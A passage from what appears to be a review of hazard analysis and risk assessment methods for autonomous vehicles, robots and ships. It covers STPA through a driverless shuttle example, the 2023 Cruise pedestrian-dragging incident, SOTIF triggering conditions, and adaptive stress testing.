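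Regulation is another likely cause. Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina note that standards exist partly to collect best practice for risk assessment. In some industries the law also requires an assessment. *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems* (Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 92 papers on methods for modern factories. It explains that European law requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before they put it on the market, and that a new regulation, which applies from January 2027, keeps this requirement. Such rules create a steady demand for methods that work on new kinds of machines.

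A standard can give a research field its name. For *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) searched for papers on ISO 21448, the standard for systems that cause danger without malfunctioning. They used its number and title as search terms and excluded papers from before 2018, because the first version came out in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. They kept 51 of the 1,014 results. This shows that a body of work formed around the standard, but some of the researchers may have already been studying the same problems and adopted the new label. But many approaches to safety don't follow standards. In *Safety for Mobile Robotic System*, Bozhinoski, Di Ruscio and colleagues (2019) examined 58 studies on software safety for mobile robots and found that only a minority of the approaches comply with safety standards.

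Later safety work also depends on risk assessment. In machinery, according to Morozov and colleagues, the assessment helps the manufacturer decide whether a machine needs more safety measures and how to design its safety system. The ASIL D rating of the shuttles' braking hazard has a similar role. Müller and colleagues found that about half of the papers they reviewed derive their safety metrics from a risk analysis. That analysis can be so simple that it contributes nothing to risk assessment itself. Papers on vehicles and robots, for example, often assign every collision the same high severity and use the distance to the nearest obstacle as a stand-in for the probability of a collision.

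Finally, a team can assess risks on paper before the system exists. The shuttle operator could run a HAZOP long before anyone builds a shuttle. About 12 percent of the approaches in the Stuttgart review are risk assessments at the design stage that use no information from operation. The best example is autonomous shipping, which Tao and colleagues describe as still at the discussion stage of research and development. They nevertheless found 62 papers on its hazards and risks, about 90 percent of them from 2017 to 2022. Researchers on other tasks can also work without a finished vehicle, and 55 percent of the approaches in the Stuttgart review use data from simulations or models. But risk assessment can begin even earlier, when there is no working software to simulate.

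The last explanation seems most convincing for ships, where plans are far ahead of operating experience. For factory machines, the legal duty is probably more important. Neither explains why only a sixth of the research on ground vehicles is about risk assessment. Test vehicles and recorded traffic data are easier to obtain in that field, and planning a safe path is an unsolved problem that researchers can test directly. The field may therefore have had more to gain from work on planning.

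### What a count of papers cannot show

Counting papers gives a careful trial on real vehicles the same weight as an untested proposal. Bozhinoski and colleagues assessed quality as well as quantity, and found that most evaluations of safety methods for mobile robots lack rigour and industrial relevance. They concluded that existing solutions were generally not ready for everyday use. Their review covers robot software rather than risk assessment alone, but it shows that researchers can publish dozens of papers without producing a method that a company could rely on.

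Publication numbers also depend on editors. Tao and colleagues trace a burst of papers on autonomous ships in 2020 to a special issue of the journal *Safety Science*. The yearly totals alone could make this burst look like a sudden rise in concern about ships.

*Comprehensive literature review of systemic safety analysis* covers 76 maritime papers from 2015 to 2024, more than half of which apply systems theory to the risks of autonomous vessels. The review presents this as a sign of researchers' confidence in STPA, the most common method in the sample. Researchers may be confident in STPA, but its popularity is not evidence that it finds the hazards that later cause accidents. Testing that would require comparing the hazards an analysis found with what happened once the ships were in service, and most autonomous ships have no such record yet.

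These counts also don't measure how much risk assessment companies do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their focus on peer-reviewed work leaves out a significant part of AI safety research, including many preprints and much of what AI companies produce. The counts probably miss an even larger share of routine engineering work. A manufacturer that assesses a machine because the law requires it has little reason to publish the worksheets, and the shuttle operator would normally keep its HAZOP in its own files.

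## Finding hazards by analysing control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the most common method in the maritime review, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the commands that people and software give within a system and ask when each one would be dangerous. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors in its landing legs signalled touchdown, but they also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which the software requirements did not mention. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 m above the surface. No part had failed, so an analysis that starts from failed parts could easily miss the accident.

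STPA has four steps. The team defines the losses and hazards, models who controls what, identifies the commands that could lead to a hazard, and works out why someone or something might give them. The team can start before a detailed design exists, because the early steps deal with what each part of the system must do, not how engineers will build it.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The shuttle team might list three:

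- L-1: someone dies or suffers an injury.
- L-2: a shuttle or other property suffers damage.
- L-3: a blocked street delays ambulances and other traffic.

The team then looks for hazards, the system states that lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. A hazard has to be something the designers or the operator can influence, so "a pedestrian falls into the road" does not qualify. "Brake failure" does not qualify either, because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Two of them matter after a collision:

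- H-1: a shuttle moves while a person is under it, touching it or directly in its way (L-1).
- H-2: a shuttle stands where it blocks traffic or where another vehicle could hit it (L-1, L-2, L-3).

Analysts turn each hazard into a safety constraint by stating what the system must not do. For example, a shuttle must not move while a person is under it, and it must not remain stopped where it blocks traffic. These constraints may conflict after a collision, if a person is under a shuttle that is blocking traffic.

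The stakeholders can rank their losses, and the ranking applies to every later result because the team traces each one back to a loss. But the ranking does not settle this conflict, because both hazards can kill. A driver might run into a stationary shuttle in the dark. To choose between the hazards, the operator would need to know how likely each death is, which STPA does not estimate.

### The control structure

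Next, the team draws a diagram of controllers, placing those with more authority higher up. Arrows pointing down represent commands, which Leveson and Thomas call control actions, and arrows pointing up represent feedback. The shuttle fleet has at least four controllers.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Operator company | procedures and staffing for the remote assistants; suspension of the service | incident reports |
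| Software supplier | software updates, maps and rules for what to do after a collision | driving logs |
| Remote assistants | "stay stopped", "you may move" | requests for help, video, vehicle status |
| Driving software | braking, steering, acceleration, pulling over | camera, lidar, wheel speeds |

The operator company directs the remote assistants. The assistants and the supplier direct the driving software, which directs the brakes, steering and motor. Each controller has a control algorithm, which is its way of choosing commands, and a process model, which is its current picture of whatever it controls. The driving software's process model includes the position of nearby people, while a remote assistant's is a mental picture built from video. An arrow in the diagram means that a command can be sent, but the command may not be obeyed.

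The team can find some problems from the diagram alone. The assistants can order a shuttle to stay where it is while its own software orders it to pull over, so the team has to decide which command takes priority. Uber's and Volvo's braking systems had the same kind of conflict in Tempe. The assistants also receive video only after a shuttle requests help. If the software moves the shuttle before requesting help, the assistants cannot prevent the movement.

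The result depends on who draws the diagram. Leveson and Thomas argue that confusing a command with feedback usually does little harm, because a later step also examines missing and delayed feedback. Leaving out a whole controller is more serious. If a separate company makes the maps and the diagram omits that company, the team may still discover its influence when tracing where the software gets its information, but it may not.

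### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The team now takes each command and considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. The table lists these for the driving software's command "pull over after a collision".

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not pull over after the shuttle hits a traffic cone and stops across a fire station exit. | H-2 |
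| Given | The software pulls over while a person is under the shuttle. | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software pulls over before passengers who are getting off have moved clear. | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software stops pulling over halfway, with the shuttle across two lanes. | H-2 |

Every entry needs a context, because whether pulling over is right or deadly depends on the situation. The context has to describe the real situation. "The software pulls over when it wrongly detects a clear path" would be a poor entry, because it mixes the dangerous command with one possible cause of it. For commands that vary in strength or direction, the team also considers whether the command could be too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction, such as pulling over towards oncoming traffic.

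Leveson and Thomas would keep the second row even though a remote assistant can order the shuttle to stop. They describe STPA as a worst-case method, and in the worst case that safeguard is late or does not work.

They also call the four categories "provably complete", but this applies only to the kinds of unsafe command. The team still has to think of the contexts. Pulling over could be right or wrong depending on whether the shuttle would stop on a steep hill, next to a burning car or in a tunnel.

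The work grows quickly. If the fleet's controllers have 30 commands between them, the table has 120 cells. With two dangerous contexts per cell and five possible causes for each, the team has 1,200 scenarios to write and review. Starting with broad commands and adding detail only where it matters keeps the number down, but the team must then judge early where detail matters.

### From an unsafe command to a requirement

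In the last step, the team works backwards from each unsafe control action to its possible causes. The controller may have failed, its control algorithm may be wrong, another controller may have sent it a bad command, or its process model may not match reality. The team also considers cases where the controller gives the right command but something prevents the vehicle from carrying it out.

One scenario for the second row of the table involves a wrong process model. A shuttle hits a pedestrian and stops. She is lying partly under the front, where the bodywork hides her from the lidar, and the camera shows only her legs. The software last recorded her beside the shuttle. It therefore registers a glancing blow to the side and a clear path ahead. Its rule for glancing blows is to pull over, so the shuttle drives forward with her underneath.

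This scenario leads to a safety requirement: *after any collision that may have involved a person, the driving software must keep the shuttle stationary until a sensor check or a remote assistant has confirmed that nobody is under the shuttle or touching it. Losing track of a person does not count as confirmation.*

The requirement creates work for other controllers. The assistants need a view of the ground around and under the shuttle, so the supplier may have to add a camera. Two assistants cover 50 shuttles, so if three shuttles need help at once, one must wait, possibly in a live traffic lane. The operator company therefore has to set a maximum waiting time and hire enough people to meet it. The mobile network can also delay a "stay stopped" command until it is too late, which is a good reason to make staying stopped the default. For security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an attacker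 could cause the same thing. Here, an attacker might send the shuttle a false confirmation that nobody is underneath.

A team has no clear way to tell when it has found enough scenarios, and several lists of causes in the handbook end in "Etc." Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, fixed like the one for unsafe control actions. He intends it to help beginners who get stuck and to help reviewers check for gaps. Reviewers can use a fixed structure to see whether a team has skipped a type of cause, but not whether it has thought of every situation in which that cause might arise.

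Like HAZOP, STPA provides little insight into components that learn from data. The team can write "the neural network does not recognise the person" as a cause, but cannot tell from the control structure when that will happen. The team can still write requirements that keep the system safe when recognition fails. The requirement above does this by having the system assume that a pedestrian it no longer detects may still be there.

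### The Cruise collision

The shuttle scenario is modelled on a real collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started to pull over and dragged her for about 6 m, at up to 12 km/h. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned, which consists of a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

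The taxi's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the vehicle the impact occurred, which it worked out from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact. At that moment, the lidars feeding the collision detection system had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact.

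The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop. To guard against classification errors, Cruise's engineers had designed the software to treat anything that was not a vehicle as a person after a collision. Its trouble classifying the woman therefore did not affect the response, but this precaution did not correct the software's error about her position.

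The taxi had feedback that could have corrected the error. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Two seconds into the manoeuvre, a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the vehicle's motion. Two seconds later, the difference in rotation between the wheels triggered a rule for degraded vehicles, which stopped the taxi. The rule responded to abnormal wheel movement, not to a trapped person. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that without this stop, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 m.

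The remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already moving, and one later recalled seeing it "already pulling over to the side". Koopman argues that the vehicle should have waited for them. He suggests that the design may have been a response to heavy public criticism of robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. If so, Cruise reduced one hazard (H-2 in the shuttle example) and thereby increased another (H-1). Listing both hazards at the start of an analysis at least lets the people who have to decide see the conflict.

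The software also braked late before the impact. Almost five seconds earlier, it had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision between them. It checked these paths only for conflicts with the taxi's route and did not consider what would happen if the two collided. In STPA terms, the feedback was adequate, but the process model did not include collisions between other road users. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when the woman landed in the lane, would have avoided contact, but the software did not send the brake command until 0.25 seconds before the impact. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

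Similar problems occurred higher up in the control structure. The remote assistants were contractors in Arizona, and their description led Cruise's incident team in San Francisco to first rate the event a minor collision. The full video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the system did not notify staff until 6:28, when it had processed all the vehicle's data. By then an engineer had worked out from the remote assistance data that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. Koopman criticises Cruise for keeping the fleet on the road after this. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

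In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company said the defect could make a vehicle try to pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", including after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. This description is almost in the handbook's format for an unsafe control action, with a controller, a command and a context.

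STPA would not necessarily have prevented the injury. The shuttle scenario above benefits from hindsight, and a team working in 2022 might have chosen other contexts. A HAZOP team could also have found the same hazard by applying the guide word "unrequested" to the pull-over function. STPA does have the advantage in a case like this that the team only has to ask when pulling over would be dangerous, and "when someone is underneath" is a fairly obvious answer. The team does not have to imagine the Nissan, the throw or the raised leg. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact.

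The evidence on the crash is also limited. Neither part of the investigation assesses Cruise's safety processes, and Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both parts present the company as favourably as possible.

### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and similar techniques, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or cases where nothing had failed. They add that STPA took much less time and money. However, they helped develop STPA, and they give no counts of their own and refer readers to workshop presentations for details.

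Counts from different methods need careful reading because an FMEA produces failure modes, a HAZOP produces deviations, and STPA produces unsafe control actions and scenarios. One dangerous behaviour can fill a single row in one method and ten in another, so a team that reports twice as many rows with STPA has not necessarily found twice as many dangerous behaviours. In the bus study, for example, the malfunctions far outnumbered the hazards they led to.

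A blind test is better evidence than a count of rows. The organisers choose a system that has had an accident, keep the accident secret and see which teams identify its cause, so they check the results against an answer that no team wrote. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation on STPA, lists a blind test by EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, on a high-pressure coolant injection system. Leveson and Thomas report that in some such tests only STPA found the cause. But one accident per system is a small sample, and a skilled team may do well with any method.

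The methods also cover different problems. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, hosts a presentation that separates unreliable behaviour from unsafe behaviour. A cabin light that often fails is unreliable but harmless, and FMEA will list it. The Mars lander's software met its requirements and destroyed the spacecraft, and the presentation assigns this kind of case to STPA. It assigns failures that are also dangerous to fault trees, HAZOP and STPA. The presentation comes from the same school as the handbook, and its diagram classifies the methods but does not test them. A HAZOP can also find some hazards that involve no failure, as the pull-over example shows.

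Research on autonomous ships offers some independent support, at least on coverage. Many of these ships will depend on people in remote operation centres on land. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager et al., 2025) examines which methods can identify hazards in such centres. It cites a review by Zhou and colleagues of hazard analysis methods for automated ships, in which STPA was the only method applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and shore. A separate review of risk models, led by Thieme, found two studies that covered this link, one using STPA and the other combining brainstorming with a Bayesian network.

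These reviews show that researchers who use STPA tend to include the remote operators, which makes sense because the method requires a diagram of who commands whom. The reviews do not show that the resulting analyses were correct. They also suggest that most researchers left out the people on shore, whichever method they used.

Older methods cover physical problems better than STPA does. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show how close components are to each other or how a fire would spread between them. Suppose the shuttle's camera and lidar share a bracket, and a minor bump knocks both out of alignment. The control structure shows them as two separate sources of feedback. An engineer who goes through the hardware part by part for an FMEA is more likely to notice the bracket. Fault trees also provide the failure probability that a team needs to show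 that its braking hardware is reliable enough. STPA does not attempt to calculate this probability.

FRAM, which Neurohr and colleagues group with methods for human factors, is based on normal variation in everyday work. An STPA analyst would record "the assistant responds too late" and look for causes. A FRAM analyst would instead ask how the assistants manage to respond in time on most days, and what happens when several small delays coincide. The two methods overlap, and a team concerned about the assistants' workload could reasonably use both.

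### Ranking the results

A team with 1,200 scenarios has to decide which to address first. Ranking them by loss helps only a little, because a large share will lead to L-1. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, offers optional extensions to the method and uses an autonomous work machine as its running example. It also covers the risk priority number, which puts a long list in order but has the same weakness in STPA as in FMEA.

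The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned the Risk-based Assessment Tool for autonomous ships. According to Neurohr and colleagues, analysts using it rate each scenario by its worst outcome, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and how often the ship encounters the conditions that make the scenario possible. Analysts do not have to estimate the probability that software contains a flaw, for which there is rarely any data. They also consider whether the people in the remote centre have enough time and attention to intervene.

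For the shuttles, this approach would give the trapped pedestrian a high priority even though such collisions are rare, because the worst outcome is death. The remote assistants are also a weak safeguard if the shuttle moves before it calls for help, as they were for Cruise. Designing the shuttle to wait for them would improve the rating, so the operator can use the ratings to compare the benefits of different fixes. The ratings are still judgements, and two teams may disagree about how effective a remote assistant is.

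### Software agents as controllers

A team can apply the same STPA steps to an AI agent that acts through software, because the handbook says a controller can be a person, a computer or an organisation. Suppose the shuttle operator uses an agent to install updates across the fleet. "Install update" is a control action, and all four kinds of unsafe control action apply. The agent might fail to install an urgent fix, install an update while a shuttle is carrying passengers, install two updates in the wrong order, or stop halfway and leave the camera and lidar software incompatible.

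In one familiar scenario, the agent's process model contains an old timetable that shows a shuttle as parked. In another, the agent treats an earlier command as successful because nothing reported a failure, which Leveson and Thomas describe as a common flaw in control algorithms. A suitable requirement would be that the agent receives a "parked and empty" signal from the shuttle itself before it starts an installation.

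Listing the commands is the difficult part. The shuttle's driving software can brake, steer, accelerate and little else, so its table has a fixed number of rows. An agent with access to a general command line can delete files, change permissions or write and run a new program, and no team can list every such action in advance. The operator can make the analysis manageable by limiting the agent to a short list of permitted actions, such as "install", "postpone" and "report". Each permission the operator adds later requires another row in the table and another set of contexts to consider.

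## Finding dangerous situations in an open environment

A team can use STPA to work out that a shuttle must not drive on when its software fails to recognise a pedestrian, but not to predict when recognition will fail. ISO 21448 deals with this problem. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour caused by functional insufficiencies.

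These insufficiencies come in two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the engineers asked for, such as Uber's omission of people who cross mid-block. A performance insufficiency is a limit on how well a component does its job, such as a camera that loses detail when part of the image is very bright. Both are harmless until a triggering condition occurs.

### Four groups of scenarios

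A scenario is a short sequence of events, such as a shuttle approaching a crossing while someone steps off the kerb. ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios in the operational design domain by whether the team knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The shuttle examples below are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in clear daylight | Area 2: fog shortens the lidar's range |
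| Unknown | Area 4: a pedestrian wears a carnival costume, and the shuttle detects her anyway | Area 3: a combination of light and road surface hides a pedestrian, and nobody has noticed |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. The team can shrink area 2 by improving the design or by keeping the shuttles off the road in fog. To shrink area 3, the team must discover the scenarios in it. This moves them to area 2, where the team can address them.

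*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the areas represent the number of scenarios, not their risk. One scenario that the fleet meets every morning can be more dangerous than a thousand that each occur once a decade. A team that has found 500 new hazardous scenarios may therefore have removed little of the risk.

In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the team first chooses acceptance criteria, then identifies insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and then estimates how likely the resulting hazards are. If the risk looks reasonable, the team tests the known hazardous scenarios and then searches for unknown ones. Whenever the risk is too high, the team modifies the system. The team evaluates the residual risk before release, and afterwards keeps looking for new problems in operation and feeds them back into the process.

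The standard leaves much unspecified. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). Patel and colleagues list the lack of unified criteria for SOTIF measures as one of the main research gaps. Two companies could both follow the standard and produce results that can't be compared.

### From low sun to a collision

Suppose a shuttle is driving west on an autumn afternoon after rain, and a woman is about to cross the street ahead.

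1. The sun is low and straight ahead, and the wet road reflects it. This is the triggering condition.
2. The glare saturates the camera image, and the neural network does not detect the woman. This is a performance insufficiency.
3. The lidar still measures an object where she is standing. However, the engineers programmed the shuttle to brake hard only if both sensors agree, because spray and plastic bags had caused false alarms. This is an insufficiency of specification.
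4. The shuttle keeps its speed, which is the hazardous behaviour.
5. The woman expects it to stop and steps out, and it hits her.

Every part has worked as built. The fault tree for the shuttle's braking was based on the assumption that either sensor alone is enough to detect a person, but the braking rule makes the shuttle depend on both.

The team can break this chain in several places. It could fit a camera that copes better with glare, let the lidar alone trigger a gentle slowdown, or lower the speed limit when the sun is ahead. It could also exclude the affected streets from the operational design domain for the minutes when the sun lines up with them, which is practical because the sun's position is predictable.

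To judge how urgent this is, the team needs to know how often the sun is low and ahead while people are crossing. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* warns that triggering conditions are generally not independent of scenarios. If the sun is low and ahead for 2% of driving time, and people are crossing for 10% of it, multiplying as if the two were independent gives 0.2%. But the sun may be low when children walk home from school. If people are crossing for 40% of the time the sun is low and ahead, the true figure is 0.8%, four times as high.

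### Lists, recordings and combinations

The low-sun chain is easy to follow once someone has written it down, but finding such chains beforehand is harder. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 papers, selected from 1,673, on corner cases, the rare and difficult situations that automated vehicles may handle badly. About half of the papers use machine learning to find or generate corner cases, a third use optimisation and search, a quarter use attacks and other stress tests, and 15% use formal methods, with some papers in several groups.

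The easiest way to start is to ask experts. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes a list that sorts triggering conditions into five groups: the environment, the infrastructure, communication and other interference, other road users, and the vehicle's own behaviour. "Low sun" belongs to the first group, but to test it, the team also has to specify how low and how bright the sun is, and its angle to the street. According to the study, this requires new kinds of statistics, with units and boundary values, and dependencies between conditions are another challenge.

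Experts would probably list low sun, but they would only see why it is so dangerous here if they knew about the braking rule. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) therefore combines the analysis of triggering conditions with a close study of the function, using collision avoidance on a mobile robot as its example. It argues that this combination can reveal hazardous scenarios that driving or simulation alone might miss.

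Recordings can reveal conditions that nobody thought of. In the low-sun chain, the camera and the lidar disagree whenever glare hides a person, even if she stays on the kerb. The fleet may record dozens of these harmless disagreements before the first collision, and an engineer who sorts them by time and street could notice the pattern. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) turns this idea into a statistical test, which infers a missing triggering condition when a pattern appears more often than chance would explain. With a 5% threshold, for example, about 50 of 1,000 wet-road scenes should look unusual by chance. If 90 do, the team has good reason to investigate wet roads.

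However, recordings only cover places and conditions in which someone has driven. Patel and colleagues mention analyses based on a German accident database that may not represent other countries. Searching for disagreements between sensors also misses cases where both overlook the person. Accident reports can add some of these cases, and researchers have built tools that turn police reports and sketches into simulations. However, only 6% of the papers in the corner-case review use real-world accident data in this way.

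Combinatorial testing covers combinations of conditions systematically without running all of them. Each of the shuttle team's simulations sets all 30 conditions at once, so it tests one version of all 435 pairs. Eight well-chosen simulations are enough to test every pair with both conditions present, both absent, and each one without the other. At a minute per simulation, this takes eight minutes, compared with about seven hours to simulate each pair separately.

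A set of simulations that covers every pair of conditions can still miss the low-sun chain, which needs at least three conditions (low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian). Covering every triple takes more simulations, though still only a few dozen, and other chains may need four conditions or a particular sequence of events. Shimanuki and colleagues cite a comparison in which combinatorial testing covered combinations better, while automated search found crashes more efficiently.

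### Adaptive stress testing

An automated search uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. Finding any failure is often too easy in an open environment, since any vehicle will crash if another car swerves into it at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing looks for the *most likely* failure instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in general terms. For the shuttle, it would work as follows.

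1. The simulator starts with a shuttle approaching a crossing and a pedestrian on the kerb.
2. A search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a small change in the pedestrian's speed or an error in the measured position.
3. The simulator advances by one time step. The shuttle's software responds as it would on the road, and the algorithm does not need to see its code. The simulator then reports how probable the disturbance was and whether a collision has occurred.
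4. The algorithm receives a reward. At each step this is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more. A run that ends in a collision earns a bonus. A run that ends without one incurs a penalty equal to the closest distance between shuttle and pedestrian, so a near miss scores better than a wide miss.
5. The algorithm repeats this many times and learns which sequences of disturbances earn the highest total.

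In symbols, the search looks for the disturbances x₀, x₁, … that maximise

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure,

where sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best total belongs to the most probable path to a failure. For example, a path with three disturbances that each have a probability of 0.1 has an overall probability of 0.001. A path with two nearly certain disturbances and one with a probability of 0.00001 is about a hundred times less likely. The search prefers the first path, in which several slightly unusual things happen together.

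*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at up to 40 km/h. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. The researchers compared Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the options tried so far, with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose these disturbances.

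| Starting positions | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | At fault in the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | car |
| Two pedestrians, one on each side | 1.61 billion | 1 million | pedestrian |

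Both algorithms found collisions in all three scenarios, and reinforcement learning found the more probable ones. Koren and colleagues write that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. The comparison is also biased towards reinforcement learning, because the tree-search figures are averages over 100 runs multiplied by 100. On average, a single run of tree search found a collision in the second scenario after about 18,500 steps.

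Only the second scenario revealed something to fix. The car responded only to people already in the road, so it had little time to react to a person walking steadily towards it from further back. Koren and colleagues suggest that it should also monitor people beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for walking into the car's path. The search's reward counted every collision as a success, so it gave no incentive to avoid such cases.

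What counts as "most likely" also depends on the pedestrian model. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course, but acknowledged that real behaviour may depend on where the vehicle is and how attentive the person is. If the shuttle team's model makes running very improbable, the search will rank a child running after a ball very low, even if children often do this near a school.

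Lee and colleagues tested a more mature system, a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In a comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. Nobody can tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the algorithm missed it when a search finds nothing, as in the other 82 encounters.

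A variant of the method compares two systems by rewarding failures that occur in one but not the other. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for each type of failure and found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. Before a software update, the shuttle operator could use the same approach to look for situations that the old version handles and the new one does not.

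Other researchers have reduced the computation the search needs and made it more widely usable. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) looks for failures in a simple, fast simulator first and uses these to guide the search in a detailed one. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) trains an algorithm to steer several ships towards one that has a collision avoidance system. The paper reports that the algorithm remains effective after that system is replaced with another version. This would help an assessor who has to test frequent updates without access to the supplier's code.

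### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

However many scenarios a team finds, it also needs an idea of how many it is still missing. The Good-Turing estimate provides one from the team's own records. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. The probability that the next observation will be of a new type is approximately

N₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once.

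Suppose the shuttle fleet has recorded 10,000 surprises, such as unexplained braking or sensors that disagree, and 120 of them are of a type seen only once. The probability that the next surprise will be of a new type is then about 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%. To see why, consider removing one record at random. Its type still appears among the remaining 9,999 unless the record is one of the 120.

If the 10,000 surprises came from a year of driving, the fleet encounters about 27 a day, or one every 180 km. It would then meet a new type roughly every three days at first, and less often as the list grows.

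The estimate rests on assumptions that a fleet can easily violate:

- The surprises are independent. If all 50 shuttles pass the same strange roadworks, they add 50 records of one type, which makes the fleet's experience look broader than it is.
- Conditions stay the same. A record from the summer says little about the first snowfall, and a new route or software update also changes which surprises occur.
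- The team sorts consistently. If it splits "low sun" into twenty types by angle and road surface, more types will have occurred only once, and the estimate will rise without any change on the road.
- The fleet records its surprises. A pedestrian whom both sensors miss and who jumps clear may leave no trace in the data.

The figure also doesn't measure severity. The next new type might be a man in a carnival costume or a child under the front bumper, and both count equally. The 1.2% is not the chance of an accident on a trip, which depends on how often surprises occur and how many lead to harm. Estimating how often failures occur requires other methods.

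Dangerous situations are also harder to find when there are many types and each is rare. Suppose a shuttle meets each of 1,000 dangerous triggering conditions once in 10 million km on average. Together they occur once every 10,000 km, or about 180 times a year across the fleet. In the first year the fleet would meet only about a sixth of the types. Even if the team fixed all of those perfectly, about five-sixths of the risk would remain. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a distribution, finding enough of the unknown hazards to be highly confident in the system's safety may be too expensive.

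This is a reason to use general safeguards as well as the list of scenarios. A shuttle that slows down whenever its sensors disagree is safer in low sun and in many situations that nobody has listed. Software that detects unfamiliar input during operation can serve the same purpose.

### Whether simulated failures are realistic

A search can produce hundreds of simulated crashes overnight, but many may be useless. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that adaptive stress testing tends to produce crashes the vehicle could not have avoided and to repeat the same types. They got a more varied set of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

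*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for highway driving. Its first search controls one other car and earns the full bonus only for a "valid" failure, in which that car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre and the vehicle under test crashed anyway. A second search varies the starting positions, lanes and speeds. Together the two searches found 60 to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone. The researchers grouped about 200 failures per system into about 12 patterns, few enough for engineers to review.

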